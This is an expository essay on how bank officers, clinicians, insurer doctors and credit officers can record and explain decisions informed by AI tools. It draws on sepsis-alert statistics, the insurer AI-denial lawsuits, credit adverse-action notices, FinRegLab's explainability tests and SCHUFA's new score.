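The bank can avoid most of the conflict by storing the values the model and the officer used instead of whole documents. The courier's record has to show that he was "overdrawn on 19 of the last 90 days", but it doesn't have to list his purchases. The bank can also limit who opens the record and set it to be deleted when the period for claims ends. If the courier needs the data for a legal claim after the bank no longer does, Article 18 of the GDPR lets him ask the bank to keep them without otherwise using them.

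The record also contains data about the officer, including how long she spent on each file. If managers use those times to rank staff, officers will leave the explanation open on the screen while they do something else. The bank should use the times only to review decisions.

Institutions may also have a less respectable reason to record little, which is that the record could be used against them. Legal 500 points out that when AI tools monitor corporate borrowers, the alerts and the log of responses can become evidence that a lender knew about a problem. The courier's lawyer could use the record to show that the officer saw a doubtful score and accepted it. But a detailed record also protects an officer who acted sensibly on what she knew, and without one the bank has to ask a court to take its word that she did.

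### Reasons written at the time and reasons written later

In May, the officer wrote: "320 left after instalment, minimum 450. Would refuse at any score." In October, the bank could give the file to a language model and ask for a letter. The letter might run to four courteous paragraphs and mention the applicant's budget, his short trading history and a difficult market for couriers. The officer never considered the market, and the model would have added it because letters of this kind often mention such things.

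A language model can still help put her note into plain words. The bank needs to check that every reason in the letter corresponds to something recorded by 12 May, and to keep both the note and the letter. arc42, a project that publishes templates for software documentation, has a similar sample requirement for a lending system. Every reason must be traceable to data recorded at the time of the decision, and if one isn't, the system must pass the case to a person.

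That check is useful but too weak by itself. The courier's overdraft was in the May data, so a letter giving it as the reason could pass the check, although the overdraft added only one of the 17 points that separated him from the reference case. Reasons given for the score have to match the stored feature scores or a rerun of version 4.2, and reasons given for the refusal have to match what the officer wrote.

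The record should show who did the reasoning as well as when it was written down. If a language model drafts the reasons in May and the officer clicks "accept", the date is right, but the text may contain none of her reasons for refusing the courier. The record should therefore include the draft and her changes. She could also write her one line before she sees any draft, which takes a few seconds.

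People also reconstruct their reasons after the fact. A doctor who writes his notes after treating a patient for suspected sepsis should record when he wrote them and, if he can, write them before the test results arrive. Once he knows the patient did have an infection, his earlier suspicion will seem better founded than it was.

If the bank finds no reasons in the courier's file, it should tell him so and have another officer reassess the application. The new officer can give him her reasons for the new decision, but neither she nor a language model can supply the missing reasons for the May decision.

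## The clinician who must justify a recommendation to a patient

Suppose a doctor on the night shift wrote only "sepsis alert at 2:00, antibiotics started." The note is honest and he wrote it at the time, but the patient can still ask whether an alert from a system that nobody on the ward can understand was a good enough reason to treat her. Several philosophers would say it was, provided somebody had tested the system properly.

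### The argument from tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), where he compared black-box models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure still why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to prescribe both, because there was good evidence that the drugs helped patients.

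London also thinks that theories about how treatments work have a worse record than tests of whether they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, quotes him calling the results of rigorous testing "frequently more reliable" than the theories behind them. Heart medicine offers some support. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since survivors with such heartbeats died more often. The doctors could explain the treatment clearly, but a trial published in 1989 found that two of these drugs raised the death rate.

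Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, rest the same conclusion on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. They list four kinds of evidence that a medical model is reliable:

- developers have checked the program and validated its results;
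- the results hold up when somebody varies the assumptions behind them;
- the model has a record of success or failure in use;
- experts in the field judge it to be sound.

A hospital can gather all four without knowing how the model reached a particular output. Durán and Jongsma think reliability can justify the doctor's *belief* that his patient is at high risk, but that he still has to deliberate about what to do.

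Experiments on explanations also support London's position. If heat maps and feature scores seldom help clinicians reject wrong recommendations, a hospital that insists on them instead of test results is choosing weaker evidence.

### This patient, this hospital, this target

A drug tends to have similar effects in different hospitals, while a model can work in one hospital and fail in another. One of the papers Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Another paper objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her reasons for doing so, and can withhold it if the patient is very different from the people in the trials.

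Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can make the same comparison with a black box, by checking the patient's age or ethnicity against the data the developers used. For this, the doctor needs the developers to disclose how they built and tested the model, but doesn't need an explanation of each output.

The reply works for differences that a description of the training data records. It works less well for lighting, which such a description would probably leave out. A hospital finds that kind of problem by testing the model on its own patients. So the objection is a reason not to rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere, but a doctor can still rely on good local figures.

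Another difficulty is that an algorithm can pass local testing by accurately predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm accurately predicted patients' future costs. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Someone who tested only the cost predictions would have approved the algorithm despite this bias.

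The target can also conflict with what a patient wants. In *Computer knows best?*, Rosalind McDougall (2019) objects that a system which ranks cancer treatments by survival presupposes that living longest matters most. Holm discusses a black box that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. He accepts that test results could give her doctor good reason to think the system is right. But the doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, and Holm thinks they can't do so properly unless the doctor can explain why the system recommends this operation over the alternatives.

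Explaining how the model works may not help the patient much. She needs to know how often the cancer returns after each operation, how certain those figures are, and what each operation would do to her life. If the system ranks treatments by five-year survival, the doctor has to know that and tell her. Drug trials also measure an outcome somebody chose, as London's defenders could fairly point out, but a published trial names that outcome and a ranked list on a screen may not.

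Blackman and Veerapen's most useful reply is that many critics confuse using a black box with following its output without question. Doctors already diagnose conditions of unknown cause, and patients consent to treatment on that basis. A doctor can treat an unexplained alert as one finding among several, as long as they know how much weight to give it.

### One alert in numbers

In a hypothetical example, 5% of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis. The hospital has measured the alert's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags) at 80% and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag) at 90%.

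Of the 50 patients with sepsis, the system flags 40 and misses 10. Of the 950 without it, the system flags 95. The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is therefore

$$\frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\%$$

About seven in ten alerts are false, although the system classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly. A brochure could truthfully advertise "90% accuracy", but a doctor who repeated this to the patient would badly mislead her. A system that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. On a ward where only 1% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 7% of flagged patients would have sepsis.

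The doctor's bedside examination changes the figure again. He presses the woman's fingertip and watches how long the colour takes to return. A slow return suggests poor circulation. Suppose the colour returns slowly in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it, whether or not the system has flagged them.

| Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
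| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged, colour returns slowly | 32 | 19 | 63% |
| Flagged, colour returns normally | 8 | 76 | 10% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 1% |

This calculation works because the fingertip test gives the doctor information the system didn't have. If he had taken the patient's temperature instead, and the system had already used it, he would be counting the same fever twice. A doctor therefore needs to know which inputs a model uses, even if he can do without an explanation of how it combines them.

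None of these percentages decides whether to treat. If p is the chance of sepsis, B the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't, treatment is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold for treating is 20%. A flagged patient's risk is above that until a normal fingertip test lowers it to 10%. If another flagged patient has reacted badly to these antibiotics before, so that the harm is twice as great for her, her threshold is 33%. The alert alone then doesn't justify treating her, even though the system is equally accurate for both women.

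### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have learned from experience that accuracy figures they didn't measure themselves can be wrong. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, supplied them with a sepsis model and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

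Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor there who told patients what Epic's figures implied would have misinformed them without meaning to.

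Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expects customers to do before using it. Epic later released a new version and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. That change is sensible, and by making it Epic largely concedes the point about relying on figures from elsewhere.

A later study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model did little better than chance on predictions made before clinicians had started acting on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from data that existed because someone already suspected sepsis, like the hour of the blood sample in the invented case. A doctor who treats such an alert as independent support for a colleague's suspicion is counting that suspicion twice.

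A weak predictor can still be useful in a good procedure. In a randomised trial at an Ohio emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022) sent doctors and pharmacists alerts based on Epic's score. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after about 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial better supports using the alert to have a patient seen sooner than citing it as proof that she has sepsis.

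A reliabilist would count this history as the right kind of evidence. But hospitals adopted the model widely before outsiders had published much of that history, and people can easily mistake wide adoption for a record of success.

### What the doctor can tell her

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, an article from March 2026, Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation from a clinician could tell the patient what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Ankolekar considers the explanation successful if the patient can answer these questions afterwards.

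This is a good list for explaining the tool, but it leaves out the clinician's own findings. With those included, the night doctor's answer could be quite short:

> "The ward's computer flagged you as possibly having sepsis, which is a dangerous reaction to infection. Only about three in ten patients it flags here have sepsis, so I examined you. Your circulation was poor, which made sepsis more likely than not. I started antibiotics because waiting could have done you more harm than a few doses you may not need. They can cause diarrhoea or an allergic reaction. We'll have test results in the morning, and if they're clear I'd suggest stopping the antibiotics."

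The clinician mentions the computer because his decision depended on both its alert and his own examination. Poor circulation alone, without an alert, would have put the patient's chance of sepsis at 17% (40 of the 230 patients with a slow return of colour), which is below his threshold. Saying that the alert only brought him to her bed and that he then relied on his examination would sound more impressive, but it would be misleading.

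He says "of ten patients it flags here" because the figure describes a group, and she may differ from the other flagged patients in ways that he hasn't noticed and the system hasn't detected. He says "here" because the figure has to come from the hospital's own check of its alerts. If the hospital has never checked them, he can't give her the figure, and he should say that he doesn't know how often the system is right on this ward.

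The answer leaves out feature scores. According to Ankolekar, 22% to 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and even highly educated people often struggle with probabilities. Too much technical detail can lead patients to give up and leave the decision to the doctor. Most patients would probably be better served by hearing "about three in ten" and having a chance to ask more.

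A busy doctor is most likely to skip explaining the alternatives. By the time the patient is awake, she can either continue the antibiotics or stop them while staff watch her closely. The doctor can recommend continuing, but he should tell her what would change his mind. If he had no findings of his own, he would have to admit that he acted only on an alert that is wrong seven times in ten. At a 20% threshold, acting on the alert alone could still be defensible for an hour or two, until somebody has time to examine her.

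### When the doctor and the tool disagree

If the woman's colour had returned normally, her chance of sepsis would have been about 10%. The doctor could then reasonably hold off, order a blood test and come back within the hour. If she asked about the alarm, he could tell her that the system had flagged a possible problem, that he had looked for signs of sepsis without finding them, and what the nurses would be watching for. If he is worried but the system has not raised an alarm, he should remember that it misses one case in five.

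Disagreement is harder to settle when the doctor can't come back in an hour. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. Suppose she thinks it is an old scar. Her patient can't tell whom to believe from overall accuracy. If the software has classified 900 of 1,000 past nodules correctly and the radiologist 920, both look excellent. But if they disagreed about 140 of the nodules, she was right about 80 of those and the software about 60. This patient's nodule is also one they disagree about, and in such cases the radiologist's advantage is small.

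A hospital can work out this figure only if it has recorded both assessments. The patient should hear about a disagreement like this, because a biopsy now and another scan in three months are both reasonable, and people differ in how they weigh the risk of a punctured lung against three months of worry. The radiologist can still say which she would choose.

Doctors may feel legally safer following an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. When an AI system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting the recommendation than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejects a recommendation therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to write down what she saw.

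### What patients say they want

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant, most jurors preferred a more accurate system that gave no explanation to a less accurate one that did. They cared more about explanations when the system was selecting job applicants.

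This is weaker support for London than it looks, because the organisers had built the trade-off into the question. In practice, a readable model is sometimes just as accurate. The jurors also compared systems in general, rather than as patients who had just been told they needed an operation.

A Danish survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), gave respondents more options. It asked roughly 1,000 adults to choose between hospitals that used AI in different ways. They cared most that a doctor remained responsible for diagnosis and treatment, then that the system was explainable, and then that it was tested for discrimination. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since someone can accept an unexplained tool as long as a doctor is responsible for what happens.

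Patients may trust medical advice less if they are told that AI helped produce it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,280 people saw the same written medical advice and only its supposed author varied. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that AI had produced it, even with a doctor's involvement. Keeping quiet about the tool out of kindness would still be a mistake if it affected the decision, because the patient would be trusting an examination that didn't happen the way she imagines.

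Explaining how an algorithm works can win back some acceptance of it. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people believe they understand a doctor's diagnosis better than an algorithm's, although they understand both poorly. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

A doctor's recommendation can also affect whether patients accept an AI diagnosis. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), survey participants imagined being patients who could choose a human doctor or an AI system to diagnose them. Just over half chose the doctor, but more participants chose the AI if their family doctor had told them it was more accurate. Patients who defer to their doctor's opinion of a tool are relying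 on the doctor to have checked it.

Nearly all these people were imagining an illness, and the studies mostly measured preferences, trust or willingness to use AI. Ankolekar's test would be a better way to judge an explanation. After a consultation, researchers could ask real patients how often the tool is wrong and what else they could have chosen.

### The insurer's doctor who signs a denial

Some clinicians have to justify decisions about patients they never meet. American health insurers employ doctors, usually called medical directors, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered. If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient typically gets a letter, and the doctor who made the decision may have spent very little time on the case.

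Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. His estate and others are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors.

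UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

A tool meant only to guide staff can still determine their decisions if their employer expects them to match its output. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge: lawsuit over UnitedHealth use of AI can continue* repeats a report by the news site STAT that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a 20-day projection, that is less than five hours. If the report is right, a doctor who recommended a week more than the program projected would have missed the goal.

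The lawsuit's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, deserves more caution. The plaintiffs base it on their allegation that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These numbers don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If so few patients appealed, the company was probably getting very little information about its own mistakes.

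In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In a 9 March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to disclose how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over records of how it assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care.

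The court did not make UnitedHealth disclose nH Predict's source code, data or rules, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Those claims depend on who made the decisions, and even a perfect explanation of the program would not show whether a doctor had considered Lokken's case.

### Three hundred thousand denials

Cigna, another large insurer, apparently used a much simpler method. A process called PxDx checks whether Cigna covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, who can approve the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, quote a former company doctor: "We literally click and submit." InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that their investigation found more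 than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending four minutes on each would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten doctors.

In a filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx speeds up approvals of covered care (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025)). It adds that medical directors see the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, that its letters give specific reasons, and that its doctors will reverse a denial if an appeal shows the service was necessary. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

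Cigna may well be right about some claims. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can quickly confirm that the two codes don't match. But the code on a bill can leave out important medical facts. Suppose a clinic orders a bone scan and bills it under "back pain", although the patient's file also records a cancer that often spreads to bone. A medical director who sees only the code can explain the denial completely, because the rule is simple, but he can't tell the patient whether the scan was necessary.

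None of the main cases has reached trial.

- **UnitedHealth:** Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence concerning the premiums that plaintiffs want back (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)).
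- **Cigna:** The court dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, but allowed some plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to members and California's law on unfair competition. On 30 October 2026 they asked to represent a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose this. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.
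- **Humana:** Patients are suing this insurer over the same kind of tool as UnitedHealth's. A judge let some claims proceed in August 2025 because they concern whether the contract allows AI in claims review (Mealey's, *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025)). The two sides were still exchanging documents in May 2026, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) records.

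### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Federal and state rules now address these practices more directly than contract law does.

| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people | New coverage rules since January 2024 | A doctor or other suitable professional reviews denials based on medical necessity. The insurer considers the individual's circumstances. Under official guidance, it can't end care on the strength of a predicted length of stay alone. |
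| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional decides what is medically necessary. AI may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care. |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from elsewhere. |

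The state laws leave out a large group of patients. Many Americans are insured by employers that pay the claims themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, which is why several of the claims against UnitedHealth failed.

It is also unclear what counts as deciding. California already required licensed professionals to make these denials before it passed SB 1120, and the plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on that older law. Cigna can answer that a doctor approved every denial. If clicking to approve a denial counts as deciding, an insurer can comply without anyone learning anything about the patient.

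Arizona's wording comes closest to closing this loophole, but a regulator still has to find out whether a doctor reviewed each case individually. It could ask an insurer which documents the doctor opened, for how long, and how often the doctor disagreed with the recommendation. It could also pick 50 denials at random and ask the doctors who signed them to explain from the patient's file why the care was unnecessary.

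## The credit officer who must justify a refusal to an applicant

When an American credit officer refuses a loan, software has often chosen the reasons the applicant receives. Many lenders convert their model's feature scores into a short list of phrases for the adverse action notice, and each step can lose or distort information the applicant needs.

### From feature scores to a letter

In a hypothetical case, a cook in Ohio applies for a $9,000 loan to repair his roof. The lender's model estimates his risk of default at 34%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. It compares applicants with its approved customers, whose average estimated risk is 12%, so his feature scores add up to the difference, 22 percentage points. The lender groups the features into themes and adds up the scores within each. An inquiry is a record that a company looked at his credit file.

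| Theme | Inputs and their scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | Past six months +3; past 30 days +2; all on file +2 | +7 |
| Payment history | Car-loan payment missed in March +6 | +6 |
| Savings | Box left blank +4 | +4 |
| Employment | Time in present job +3 | +3 |
| Credit cards | Balances as a share of limits +7; age of oldest card −5 | +2 |

The lender maps each theme to a reason code, a standard phrase for a ground of refusal. It then ranks the themes and keeps the top four, because the official commentary on Regulation B considers a longer list unlikely to help. The cook's letter gives these reasons:

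- Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report
- Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
- Insufficient savings
- Length of employment

His card balances are missing from the list, although they had the highest score of any single input. The lender had grouped them in one theme with the age of his oldest card, which counted in his favour, so the two scores largely cancelled out. If each had had its own theme, the balances would have tied for first place and his time in the job would have dropped off the list.

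Rerunning the model with his card balances at the level typical of approved customers lowers his estimated risk to 18%, which would get him the loan. Rerunning it with a typical number of inquiries instead lowers the risk only to 29%, and the lender would still refuse him. The letter therefore lists first a factor that would not have changed the result by itself and omits one that would have. The lender could catch this by rerunning the model for each theme and each large input before choosing the reasons.

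Upstart, an American company whose models assess loan applications for banks and credit unions, describes similar steps in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It computes SHAP scores for each applicant, adds them up within groups of similar inputs, and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant. Upstart's own account includes no test results and does not explain what happens when inputs in the same group cancel out. The company was also developing software to group inputs by meaning, but this might not help the cook, since both of his card inputs are about credit cards.

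Citing "insufficient savings" would be inaccurate, because the cook left the savings box blank and may have plenty. Upstart checks for blank answers and would instead write "lack of information regarding current savings and investments." This wording is better because he then knows he can send a bank statement.

The reason "Delinquent past or present credit obligations" is accurate but vague. If it refers to a missed car payment that belongs to someone else, the applicant needs the car lender's name and the month to spot the mistake. The lender that refused him had both details but dropped them when it converted the input into a standard phrase.

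The stated reason for a refusal can also get the direction of a risk factor wrong. Upstart gives the example of a model that treats *low* balances as the risk for a particular applicant, whose letter should therefore not cite high ones. Upstart's software compares the proposed statement with the applicant's data and, if necessary, picks one that fits better. As described, this check doesn't establish that lower balances would have reduced the applicant's estimated risk.

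Upstart planned that by the end of 2024 a language model would draft a message for each group of inputs and a person would revise it before use. This seems safer than having the model write every letter, because someone can check each message before thousands of applicants receive it. But a shared message can't mention the cook's payment in March unless the lender leaves a space for such details.

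With the information it already had, the lender could have written:

> "Our model estimated your risk of default at 34%, and we don't lend above 20%. Your card balances were 92% of your limits. Your car lender reported a missed payment in March. Five companies checked your credit file in the past six months. We had no information about your savings. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, you can send us evidence and an officer will reassess your application."

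This is a much better explanation, but the officer still has to justify the 20% limit.

### The FinRegLab tests

Even a careful letter will mislead the applicant if the feature scores single out the wrong inputs. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, worked with two Stanford professors to test explanation tools on lending data. It published the results in April 2022 and expanded them in July 2023.

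Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of American consumers. They built four models, ranging from a logistic regression with just over forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. Seven technology companies ran their own explanation tools on these models, and the researchers added some free tools. Four of the companies also supplied models they had trained on the same data.

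Since nobody knew the true explanation of any prediction, the team judged the tools in three ways:

- **Fidelity:** whether a tool reliably identified inputs related to the prediction. The tests included changing the inputs a tool had picked out and recording how the model's output moved.
- **Consistency:** whether different tools identified the same inputs.
- **Usability:** whether the information helped someone do a task, such as helping a consumer improve their chance of approval.

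FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some tools reliably identified important inputs even for complex models, but that none was best at every task. Results also depended on which tool people chose, how they used it and how well they understood the data.

The study also found that explanations are of limited use in addressing discrimination. Lenders traditionally look for the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups, then remove or adjust them. In the tests, this made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Software that generated many alternative models found better ones without needing an explanation of the original. So a lender that wants to know whether its model is unfair to a group shouldn't rely on the reasons in its refusal letters.

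These results are good evidence that a lender can find a tool that works, but weaker evidence that its current tool does. The companies ran their own products, and a bank's staff may use them less skilfully. The data provider also hid some input names, which made it harder for the companies to use their knowledge of credit. Consistency is the weakest of the three tests, because tools built on the same method can agree and all be misleading. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, though the report openly discusses the tools' limits.

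Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP performed poorly, which gives lenders more reason to run their own tests. FinRegLab (April 2026) lists steps lenders can take when they adapt their notices to machine learning, including checking whether particular techniques are reliable in particular contexts.

The cook's lender could start with 500 old refusals. For each one, it would set the input given as the first reason in the letter to a typical value and rerun the model. It would then do the same with inputs the letter left out and compare the results.

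### When the applicant asks for a person

A request for human review is useful only if the officer can do something about the refusal. Suppose the cook sends proof of $11,000 in savings and a letter from his car lender admitting it recorded the missed payment by mistake. If the officer can correct the data and rerun the model, his estimated risk falls to 19% and she can approve the loan without needing to understand the model.

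The officer's task is harder if the data are right but the applicant objects to the reasoning. He might say that five companies checked his file because he was comparing interest rates. Rerunning the model would give the same answer, so the officer has to judge whether his explanation is credible and whether he can afford the instalments. For that she needs his application, credit report and bank statements, and the authority to override the model.

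The OCC, which supervises American national banks, took a similar view in guidance for its examiners in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the agency warned that someone who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, in higher-risk uses, the agency looks for reviewers with enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The guidance is mainly about newer kinds of AI, but these requirements are sensible for any review of a refused loan.

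A review can fail if the officer lacks the information or authority to reconsider the decision. An officer who sees only the four reason codes doesn't know enough to disagree with them. Even with more information, she can't change the decision if she can only make recommendations to a manager who never accepts them. In either case, she should tell the applicant that she can correct errors in his data but can't reconsider the decision, because presenting the review as a full reassessment would deceive him.

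An officer has even less to go on when the score comes from an outside agency, because she may receive only a number. She can still tell the applicant:

- which agency supplied the score, and when;
- what the score was, and the minimum her bank accepts;
- whether he would have got the loan with a better score;
- how to get his data from the agency and dispute any errors.

The credit officer should not guess why the applicant's score was low. If she says "it's probably your old phone contract", he may spend weeks trying to fix something that made no difference. In Europe, the court judgments on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet can require the agency itself to explain. In the United States, the lender must tell the applicant which agency supplied a report used against him.

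The officer remains responsible for her own part, such as working out the applicant's budget. If the bank refuses everyone below a certain score, somebody at the bank should be able to explain why it trusts the agency and how it chose that score.

### SCHUFA publishes its score

The German credit agency SCHUFA has tried to let people work out their own scores. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a version that uses twelve criteria, including payment defaults, instead of about 250 pieces of data, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says the score ranges from 100 to 999 points and promises that people and companies will see the same score for the first time. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can calculate it themselves. Biallo (2026) cites SCHUFA's assurance that age, origin, gender and name are not among the criteria.

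SCHUFA's change brings its score close to a readable model, so an officer could go through the criteria with an applicant one at a time. The change is substantial, although SCHUFA's description of the score as the world's first completely transparent one is advertising.

Many lenders don't use it yet. According to SCHUFA's 2026 status report, *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of companies have switched from the agency's older industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of the year. Banks generally have to notify their supervisory authority and get its approval before switching.

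During the changeover, an applicant may see a good score on his phone and not realise that the bank used a different one to refuse him, so the officer must first find out which score the bank used. If it was one of the old industry scores, the officer can't use the new criteria to explain the refusal.

vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints about the new score from people whose rating had fallen from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although their finances hadn't changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints can't show how common such drops are, since people whose rating rose had little reason to write in.

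A person in this position could add up every point and still not know why the rating fell, because the method changed. SCHUFA would have to explain the drop by comparing the new calculation with the old one, which it never fully published. To justify the drop, it would need evidence that the new method predicts repayment better or is fairer.

### The Apple Card inquiry

A lender can have lawful reasons for a credit decision and still fail to explain them to the customer. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and set the limits. According to Hansson, Apple's customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and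 his wife's.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through apparently neutral rules. For the customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as income, debts and missed payments. The department pointed out that spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for example if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

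The department did find shortcomings in customer service and transparency, which it said Apple and the bank had since taken steps to correct. These shortcomings probably caused much of the harm. A customer could have checked and argued with an answer like "Your husband has held credit cards in his own name for 15 years and you have held one for two." Blaming the algorithm neither explained nor justified the decision to her, and she could reasonably suspect that the real reason was her sex.

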